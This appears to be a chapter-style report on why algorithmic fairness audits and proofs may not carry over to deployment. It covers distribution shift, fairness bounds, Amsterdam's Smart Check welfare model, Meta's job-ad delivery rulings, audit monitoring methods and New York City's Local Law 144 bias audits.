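A company that knows the audit data before committing to a model can cheat without breaking the cryptography. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that such a company's model can pass with almost no parity gap and then have nearly the largest possible gap on new people from the same population. They judged six of nine published schemes for proving properties of models at least partly vulnerable. FairProof and OATH were not among the six, because they check the cases that real applicants submit.

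The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws the data. The proof then also supports a claim about the population, although sampling error remains. For an audit of accuracy, Luck and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 fresh cases, a model whose error rate is more than four percentage points above the limit has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. The auditor still has to find cases that represent the people on whom the company will use the model.

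A commitment prevents a company from changing a dataset later, but it does not show that the records are real. For training data, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, though they leave open how to do this efficiently. A signature would show who supplied the record, but someone would still have to check whether its contents were true.

A proof also does not help with choosing the criterion. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health model that used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need. A proof that the model predicted costs accurately would not have made cost a good stand-in.

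Defenders of these methods can reply that a narrow claim anyone can check is better than a broad one nobody can. Franzese and colleagues argue that companies will never adopt audits that expose their models and training data, so the realistic alternative to a limited proof may be trusting the company's word. This is a good argument for using proofs, provided the certificate claims only what was proved. A regulator who reads "The committed model has a parity gap below five points on these 45,000 records" can work out what still needs checking, but one who reads "mathematically proven fair" may conclude that no further checks are needed.

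## Why fairness on test data may not carry over to use

A proof that a model has a small parity gap on 45,000 records applies only to those records. As the warehouse example showed, the impact ratio can fall when different people apply, even if nobody changes the model.

### What a random sample supports

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 men and 10,000 women at random from last year's applicants and finds that the model selects half of each group. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the parity gap among all of last year's applicants was no more than about 1.4 percentage points. This claim covers only those applicants, that version of the model and that threshold. The 1.4-point margin accounts only for sampling error. Testing ten times as many of last year's applicants would shrink it to about 0.4 points but add no information about next year's applicants.

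An auditor cannot draw a random sample of people who have not applied yet. To extend the test result to them, the auditor has to assume that they resemble last year's applicants in everything that affects the model's decisions, and the test provides no evidence for that assumption. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, gives three possible explanations when an audit finds no disparity: none exists, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. Even if the first explanation is correct, it applies only to the population tested.

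Developers usually split one dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Researchers call this in-distribution testing, because both parts come from the same population. It shows whether the model did more than memorize its training records, but not how it will treat people from a different population.

A distribution shift is a difference between the audit population and the deployment population. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) list several causes, such as economic change and the reuse of a model in a new setting. The model can also cause a shift. Once people know how a bank decides on loans, some will change the details that affect the decision and others will stop applying.

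### The same model with different applicants

Suppose a model selects 80% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, whether they are men or women. In the audit, half the men and half the women have experience, so the model selects 50% of each. The employer then uses the model in a region where only 30% of the women who apply have experience, and the share of women it selects falls to 38%.

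| | Experienced | Inexperienced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, audit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Women, audit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Men, in use | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Women, in use | 30% | 70% | 38% |

The women's new rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The impact ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.76, which is below four-fifths.

The model still treats women and men with the same experience alike, so a paired test that swapped names would find no difference. Whether the 12-point gap is unfair depends on whether the job requires experience, but a certificate guaranteeing a ratio of at least 0.8 would be wrong either way.

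The ratio fell because the shift changed only one group. If the share of experienced men had also dropped to 30%, both groups would have a selection rate of 38% and the ratio would still be 1.0. A shift can also raise the ratio. If the auditor had tested the model in the second region and the employer had used it in the first, the model would have failed the audit but passed in use.

### Which measures survive which shift

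How a shift affects each fairness measure depends on what changes. Let X stand for an applicant's features, such as experience and qualifications. As before, A is the applicant's group, and Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well.

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of features in a group changes, but people with given features are as likely to do well as before. P(X | A) changes and P(Y | X, A) does not.
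- **Label shift:** the share of a group who would do well changes, but capable people have the same features as before, and so do unsuited people. P(Y | A) changes and P(X | Y, A) does not.
- **Change in the relation between features and outcomes:** the same kinds of people apply, but their features now predict something different. P(Y | X, A) changes and P(X | A) does not.

An employer may cause a covariate shift by advertising in a new region. Label shift occurs when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. If a warehouse installs new machines that make old experience worthless, the relation between experience and performance changes.

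| What changes | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of features (covariate shift) | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Share who would do well (label shift) | Can fail | Survives | Can fail |
| Relation between features and outcomes | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |

Equalised odds still holds under label shift because the model's decisions depend only on features. If capable women have the same features as before, the model selects the same share of them, however many there are. Suppose the rates of 80% and 20% in the example apply to capable and unsuited applicants instead of experienced and inexperienced ones. When the share of capable women falls from 50% to 30%, the model still rejects 20% of capable women and selects 20% of unsuited women. But the women's selection rate falls from 50% to 38%, and the share of selected women who would do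 well falls from 80% to 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The model now fails demographic parity and predictive parity.

Covariate shift can also change the error rates. Suppose that 70% of experienced applicants and 30% of inexperienced ones would do well, and that the model can tell applicants apart only by experience. It rejects 38% of capable women in the audit but 50% in the new region, where more of the capable women are inexperienced.

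The third kind of shift is the hardest to notice because the same people apply and the model selects the same share of each group. The impact ratio therefore stays the same even if the model has begun to reject capable women and select unsuited men, so an employer that tracked only the ratio would miss the change.

If an auditor proves that a model is individually fair, meaning that it treats every possible pair of similar applicants alike, the proof holds even if the mix of applicants changes. But a change in the job may alter which applicants count as similar.

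In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) state similar conditions using causal graphs. They warn that real shifts are often compound, meaning several things change at once, and that fairness on any of these measures may then fail to carry over.

### How far the gap can grow

An auditor can bound the damage without knowing exactly how the population will change, given a limit on how much it will. One measure of that change is the total variation distance, which for each group is

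δ = ½ × Σ |share with profile x in the audit − share with profile x in use|

where the sum runs over all profiles x. It equals the largest possible change in the share of the group that falls into any category. The people the model selects form one such category, so a group's selection rate cannot change by more than δ. In the worst case, one group's rate rises by its full distance and the other's falls by its full distance, so

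parity gap in use ≤ parity gap in the audit + δ(men) + δ(women)

In the example, δ is 0 for men and ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 for women. The gap can therefore grow from zero to at most 20 points, compared with the actual 12. The bound is loose because it must hold for every model. For a model that selects all experienced applicants and no inexperienced ones, the gap would be 20 points. An auditor relying on this bound could guarantee only that women's selection rate would be at least 30%, which is an impact ratio of 0.6.

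Chen and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by using what the auditor knows about the model. For covariate shift, the amount added for each group is

√( β(1 − β) × V )

Here β is the group's selection rate in the audit, and V is the variance of the weights that would make the audit population match the deployment population. In deployment, experienced women are 0.6 times as common as in the audit and inexperienced women 1.4 times as common, so V is 0.16. With β at 0.5, the result is again 0.2. If the model had selected only 10% of women in the audit, the result would be 0.12. This bound therefore helps most when a model selects very few people or nearly everyone.

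For label shift, the amount added for each group is the change in its share of capable people, multiplied by the difference between the model's selection rates for capable and unsuited people. In the label-shift version of the example, this is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, which is exactly the gap that appears. Chen and colleagues point out that label shift therefore affects a more accurate model more, because its selection rates for capable and unsuited people are further apart. A model that selected people at random would be unaffected, because the two rates would be equal.

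In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) certify the highest average error a model could have on any population within a set distance of the original one. They consider only populations in which both groups have the same base rate. Their method divides people into cells by group and outcome, measures the model's error in each cell, and searches for the permitted mix of cells that gives the highest average error.

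Suppose the model is wrong about 30% of capable women and 10% of everyone else, and that capable women, unsuited women, capable men and unsuited men each make up a quarter of the population. The average error is 15%. Kang and colleagues use the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(old share × new share)

where the sum here runs over the four cells. If H can be at most 0.1, the worst mix raises the share of capable women to about 36%, and the average error to about 17%. When only the sizes of the cells change, this certificate is tight, meaning that some permitted population actually has that error. When people within a cell can change too, it is looser. Kang and colleagues checked both versions on six datasets, using 30,000 randomly generated populations.

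A model's unfairness can exceed a bound on its average error. In this example, the model misses capable women 20 percentage points more often than capable men, which exceeds the certified bound of 17%. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error in every cell is at most ε, the parity gap and the gaps in error rates are also at most ε, but here ε would be 30%. The restriction to equal base rates is a bigger limitation, because an employer cannot control the base rates among its applicants. This restriction excludes the label-shift example, where 50% of the men and 30% of the women are capable.

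Later certificates allow other kinds of change. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far people's features move. An applicant pool with slightly less experience counts as close to the original, even if no profile appears in both pools. Their method finds the worst disparity within a given distance and accounts for the auditor having only a sample. But it assumes that the share of people in each combination of group and outcome stays fixed, so it doesn't cover label shift.

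The newest of these methods, from *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026), deals with changes in the relative size of the groups. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from zero to 100%. The largest possible change, 40 percentage points, equals the parity gap. A model trained to keep its overall rate stable therefore has a small parity gap. This guarantee holds for any mix of groups, so the developer doesn't need to know the mix in advance. The demographic-parity version assumes that the makeup of each group stays the same, so it would not have helped in the new region, where the women who applied had less experience.

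### Estimating the size of the shift

All these bounds except the last require a limit on the size of the shift, which an auditor cannot get from the audit data alone. An auditor who also has data on the deployment population can compare the two datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, did this for chest X-rays from different hospitals. They used the total variation distance to compare how common each disease was. To compare the images, they used a separate model to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then tested whether the lists differed more between hospitals than chance would explain.

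Schrouff and colleagues try to find out which part of the population changed. For example, they test whether diagnoses differ between two places for reasons other than age and sex by weighting the patients so that both places have the same mix of ages and sexes, then comparing how common each diagnosis is. This requires some diagnosed patients from the new place. With few patients, the test can easily miss a shift, and it cannot detect changes in anything that wasn't recorded. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend it for finding problems, not for showing that there are none.

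An auditor who has the features and groups of the new applicants can run the model on them and measure the parity gap directly, without a bound. Bounds are most useful before such data exist, or for error rates when the new applicants' outcomes aren't yet known. The auditor then has to guess from experience how much the new applicants will differ, for example by checking how much the share of experienced women varied over the employer's last ten rounds of hiring. An employer hiring in a new country or for a new kind of job has no such history to check.

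The problem is worse when the data has many features. Almost every résumé is unique, so two samples from the same population share hardly any complete profiles, and a naive estimate of the total variation distance between them is close to its maximum of 1. A bound based on that estimate would allow any parity gap.

The auditor can avoid guessing by working backwards from the criterion. In the example, the women's selection rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × e, where e is the share of women with experience. The men's rate is 0.5, so the ratio is at least 0.8 if the women's rate is at least 0.4, which requires e to be at least one third. A certificate could say that the model meets the four-fifths rule if half of the men and at least a third of the women who apply have experience, as long as the model's selection rates for experienced and inexperienced people stay the same. The employer could check the shares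 with experience by counting its own applicants. Real models use many more features, so the auditor would have to pick the few that affect the ratio most.

### Models tested in other places and years

A model's fairness can vary widely from one place to another. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to train models in single states to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then tested each model in the other 49 states. The gap in selection rates between racial groups could grow or shrink, and they found no way to predict which. They then adjusted the models to give equal selection rates in their home state, but some of the adjusted models no longer did so in other states.

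Parity varied much less over time than between states. A model trained on nationwide data from 2014 became slightly less accurate over the next four years, but its parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a correction, so a test on 2014 data did predict fairness in 2018. Ding and colleagues leave open why parity was more stable over time.

Chen and colleagues studied the same surveys one state at a time and compared women with men. They found that a model trained on a state's 2014 data could have a larger parity gap by 2018, so the national average may hide changes in individual states. States differed mainly in people's features, while the change over time was mainly in the share of high earners. Their bound for label shift overestimated the change from 2014 to 2018 but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, their bound for demographic parity was useful only for some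 model thresholds.

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states. On other cases from those clinics, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, a gap most auditors would accept. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The Colombian patients were somewhat older and had a different mix of conditions. The images also differed, even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For one group of benign growths in older women, a typical US case had three photographs and a typical Colombian case had five.

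Fairness can also fail to transfer within one hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on patients in general intensive-care units and tested it in the cardiac units of the same medical centre. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both places, so a certificate that gave only the size of the gap would have remained true. But the model's accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was among the lowest of any age group in the general units and among the highest in the cardiac units.

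The researchers then corrected the model so that its error rates were equal across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in those units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units. An auditor with data only from the general units would have recorded a clear improvement.

In the largest of these experiments, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on images from five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam. The models predicted four findings, and the researchers compared error rates by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. For each of the 16 combinations of a finding and a characteristic, they checked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere.

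For diagnosing fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured across age groups, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98, so the Boston test was an excellent guide to which models would be fairest. For collapsed lungs, with fairness measured across combinations of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 correlations, eight were at least 0.5, three were positive but weak, and five were negative. Even a correlation of 0.98 concerns only the ranking of the models. The fairest model in Boston could also be the fairest in Hanoi and still have an unacceptable gap there.

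Accuracy carries over more predictably than fairness. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that image models that are more accurate on test data are usually also more accurate on data from elsewhere, and Yang and colleagues saw the same in their X-ray models. A fairness gap, however, is the difference between two groups' results, so it can change a great deal even when both results move in the same direction. One X-ray model, trained in California, wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, its error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, and the difference grew to 3.2 points. Developers who have learned to rely on test data for accuracy may mistakenly expect it to be as reliable for fairness.

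Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model when only the original data are available. They measured how easily someone could work out a patient's race, age or sex from a model's internal calculations. Choosing the model that revealed least about these characteristics led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original test, on average over 42 combinations of dataset, finding and characteristic. This can help developers choose a model, but an auditor can't use it to determine how large the gap will be in a new hospital.

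Nobody has yet found a reliable rule for when a test will predict fairness elsewhere. The clearest successes are the nationwide income model, which was tested on data from the same country four years later, and some of the X-ray tasks, which have no obvious explanation. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and from models that researchers built for their studies. Hiring may be different, but pymetrics models passed on a reference group and then showed disparities among real applicants, which suggests that hiring has the same problem.

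*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested adding training data from more places, using intensive-care records, and found it an unreliable remedy. How much the model improved for a group was not significantly related to the number of patients added from that group or to the similarity of the new source. *The Case for Local AI Development*, which concerns X-ray tools that screen former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis, warns that tools trained elsewhere lose accuracy unevenly across groups of patients.

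Testing a model where it will be used is more dependable, but few developers do it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of models that interpret scans of unborn babies. Only 27 tested the model on data from a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy on that data was typically 6.4 points lower. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None of the 78 set a fairness threshold in advance.

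## What happened when tested systems went into use

The city of Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias, corrected it, tested it again and then measured how it treated real applicants, so outsiders can compare the fairness results from before the launch with those in use. Such cases are rare. Rotterdam and the French social security agency told journalists that they had never checked their welfare models for bias in this way.

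### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city built Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. It did not use sex, nationality or age.

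Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the data. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures mean little.

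The city's fairness criterion was the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by all applicants in that group. The city chose it to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's criterion) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
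| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the city's criterion, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. By the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants were worse off, because flags on them were more often wrong. The two measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, as was the case with COMPAS. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants needed investigation. With those base rates, a model could meet the city's criterion exactly, by wrongly flagging 13.7% of each group, and still wrongly flag 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed none.

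The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

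To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had needed investigation now counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. The city did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often in testing, and the city measured a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the difference in the last row of the table grew. The disadvantage of full-time parents also grew, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

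Before the pilot, the city described the model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The latest version, from September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still contains this claim.

During the pilot, which ran for several months in 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, so the bias had reversed. According to the journalists, it also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs.

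The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, summarises the official evaluation differently, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives had fallen, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the false positives cannot both be right for the same comparison, because more flags with the same success rate must include more wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two over the same months.

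The accounts of the bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the z-score is about 1.4, and chance could easily explain the difference. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the z-score is about 2.1, which is statistically significant. In both cases, women would be 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The journalists may therefore have described the measured rates correctly, and the city may have been right that those rates did not settle whether the model was biased.

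Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the threshold. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. If 7% of real applicants needed investigation and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that an applicant needed investigation. Raising the threshold would have solved that problem.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have overshot because applicants in 2023 differed from those in 2021, or part of the change may have been chance. The labels were also unreliable. The city admitted that deciding which past cases were worth investigating was partly subjective, and Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher, warned that a model trained on past investigations would inherit their biases.

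Critics had objected before the launch. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates advised the city in March 2022 to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. He also doubted that a government may legitimately use past data to judge behaviour it cannot predict.

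In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Its manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In effect, the city presumed the model was biased until the data ruled it out, as in an equivalence test.

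The city did not hold its caseworkers to that standard, and they went back to screening applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. His objection is reasonable, since the city's own test had found that bias. But the pilot had not clearly shown that the model was more accurate, so the city had little benefit to weigh against the risk.

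### Thresholds, staff and connected tools

The way employers use a model can change its effects even if the applicants stay the same. Suppose men's and women's scores from a hiring tool follow bell curves with the same spread, but the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. An employer that advances half of the men will advance 40% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.80. An employer with fewer vacancies that advances only 10% of the men will advance 6.3% of the women, for a ratio of 0.63. An audit of the first employer would therefore mislead the second, although both bought the same tool. If an employer always interviews the ten highest scorers, the score needed for an interview also changes with every pool of applicants.

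Staff can add a disparity to a model's recommendations or remove one, and an audit of the scores alone would not detect either change. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and recruiters turn down five of the recommended men and 15 of the recommended women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1.0 for the tool's recommendations but 35/45, or 0.78, for interviews. In Amsterdam, an enforcement officer checked each flag before anyone investigated, and other staff could refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

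An auditor can locate the source of a disparity by measuring each stage separately. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used a simple risk profile to help choose students for checks on their grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the profile contributed to indirect discrimination. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit examined three stages by migration background, which were the pool of students who could be checked, the risk profile, and the selection staff made by hand. It also measured how far staff followed the algorithm's predictions.

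Small disparities can build up when applicants go through several tools in turn. If a CV screener, an online test and a video-interview tool each have an impact ratio of 0.9, each passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio for getting through all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which fails the rule.

### Who gets to see a job advert

An audit of a screening tool covers only people who applied, so it cannot detect a disparity in who heard about the job. If a platform shows an advert to 900 men and 100 women, and a tenth of each group applies, the applicants are 90 men and 10 women. A screening tool that then selects half of each group has an impact ratio of 1.0, but 45 of the 50 people it selects are men.

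Facebook's system chooses which users see an advert, even if the advertiser asks to reach all adults. The campaign group Global Witness tested this in six countries by paying for adverts that linked to real job vacancies. In the Netherlands it ran nine gender-neutral adverts and asked Facebook to show them to residents aged 18 or older, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. The table gives British results from Global Witness, and Dutch results from Ekklesia and from *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira.

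| Country | Job advertised | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |

These results come from the live system, so nobody has to assume that test users resemble real ones. They do not show why the audiences differed. Facebook's algorithm learns from clicks and may have learned that men click more often on adverts for mechanic jobs. Men are more likely to have trained as mechanics, which could also explain some of the difference.

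*Auditing for discrimination in algorithms delivering job ads* describes a test that separates qualifications from other reasons a job advert might reach more men or more women. The researchers ran two adverts at the same time for similar jobs at two companies, one of which employed a larger share of men. The jobs required similar qualifications, so differences in qualifications should have affected both audiences equally. On Facebook the audiences still differed by sex in a way that qualifications could not justify, but the researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn.

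An algorithm can still show job adverts mostly to men when users' sex is hidden from it. In 2019 Facebook settled five US lawsuits and agreed that its algorithm would not consider gender or age when choosing who saw job adverts. ProPublica's *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers* then described an advert from a company that wanted applicants of both sexes. More than 20,000 people saw it, and 87% of them were men. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reported another outside test, in which an advert for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women.

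On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* summarises the reasoning. Global Witness had no access to the model and tested it by buying a small number of adverts. The results created a presumption of discrimination and shifted the burden of proof to Meta, which failed to rebut the presumption. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it found.

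HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that Meta declined to comment on the ruling. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* quotes a statement in which the company said it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. This does not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted either sex.

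On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, also found indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

### A settlement with numerical targets

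The Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery of housing adverts in the United States discriminated by race, sex and disability. In June 2022 Meta agreed to a settlement that required it to build a new system and accept continuous checks on these adverts.

The agreed measure compares each advert's eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices, with its actual audience, the people who see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the actual one, the variance is eight percentage points. Meta's new software, the Variance Reduction System, measures the actual audience while an advert runs and adjusts delivery to reduce the variance.

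The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance by sex had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the covered adverts, and the variance by estimated race or ethnicity had to be no more than 10% for 81.0% of them. Meta does not ask users for their race, so it had to estimate it, which could introduce errors into its figures. Meta had to report every four months, and an outside firm, Guidehouse, had to verify its compliance. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

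Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the new system by buying adverts, and reported in 2025 that it reduced the variance. But it raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They criticised the settlement for counting how often Meta showed an advert instead of how many people saw it. Under that measure, showing an advert ten times to one woman counts the same as showing it once to each of ten women. The settlement also allowed Meta to close a gap by reducing access for everyone.

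Despite these serious weaknesses, the settlement let regulators see whether the system met its targets in each period as adverts and users changed, which a single audit cannot show. But the targets allowed nearly one advert in five to exceed the limit for race.

### How monitoring works

An employer can monitor a hiring model in a similar way by recomputing each group's selection rate every month and calling in an auditor if the rates differ too much. The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month, and the model has so far selected half of each group. Chance alone will typically move the monthly gap by about seven percentage points. An alarm that goes off when men lead by 21 points in a single month will almost never be false. But if women's true selection rate falls to 38%, the alarm will take about ten months on average to go off.

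A running total detects the change sooner. Each month, the employer adds the men's lead in percentage points, subtracts an allowance of six, and resets the total to zero if it is negative:

new total = max(0, old total + this month's gap − 6)

While the model treats both groups alike, the allowance keeps bringing the total back to zero. With a true gap of 12 points, the total grows by about six a month and passes 21 after roughly four months. False alarms are about as rare as with the simpler rule. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum chart. A second total can detect gaps in the other direction. Sequential tests such as the betting method can also serve as alarms.

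Some changes justify a new audit before any alarm goes off. They include retraining the model, moving the threshold, using the tool for a different kind of job and giving staff new instructions for using the scores. An alarm shows only that the rates have changed, so an auditor still has to find out whether the model, the applicants or the staff caused the change, and whether it is unfair.

Alarms based on error rates come later because they depend on outcomes. An employer may need a year to learn whether a new employee does the job well, so a model could treat applicants unfairly for months before the employer had enough outcomes to notice. In Amsterdam, investigations showed which flags were wrong, but most unflagged applications were not investigated, so it was hard to count the ones the model should have flagged.

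The delay is longer for small groups. If a group sends ten applications a month, it takes more than six years to collect the roughly 750 needed to estimate a parity gap to within five percentage points, and the employer will probably have replaced the model by then. Pooling data from similar jobs would be quicker but could hide a disparity in one of them.

Many organisations also lack data on the groups they need to compare. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* tests a partial remedy on the student-finance profile. The remedy is software that sorts people into clusters with similar features and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats unusually badly. It uses no data on protected groups. In the Dutch data, it highlighted known disparities between students of Dutch origin and students with a non-European migration background. Experts must then judge whether a cluster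 corresponds to a protected group and whether its treatment is justified. The software can miss a disparity if members of the disadvantaged group are spread evenly across the clusters.

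## New York City's mandatory bias audits

Employers seldom publish audits of their hiring software. In July 2023, under Local Law 144, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring tools and publication of the results. Researchers have since studied the published audits, the auditors who did them, and the many employers that published nothing.

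### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules and defined "substantially assists" narrowly. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore does not apply if recruiters give a score and an interview equal weight.

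An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

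The auditor reports each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or its scoring rate if the tool scores them. The scoring rate is the share of a group's members who score above the median of everyone in the sample. The auditor then uses these rates to compute impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover age or disability.

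*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reproduces one of these audits, which the firm ConductorAI prepared for the broadcaster NBC. The audit covers about four million applicants. Men and women both had a scoring rate of 47%. Among racial groups, Asian applicants had the highest rate, at 50%, and Native American applicants had the lowest, at 43%, which gave them an impact ratio of 0.85.

The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

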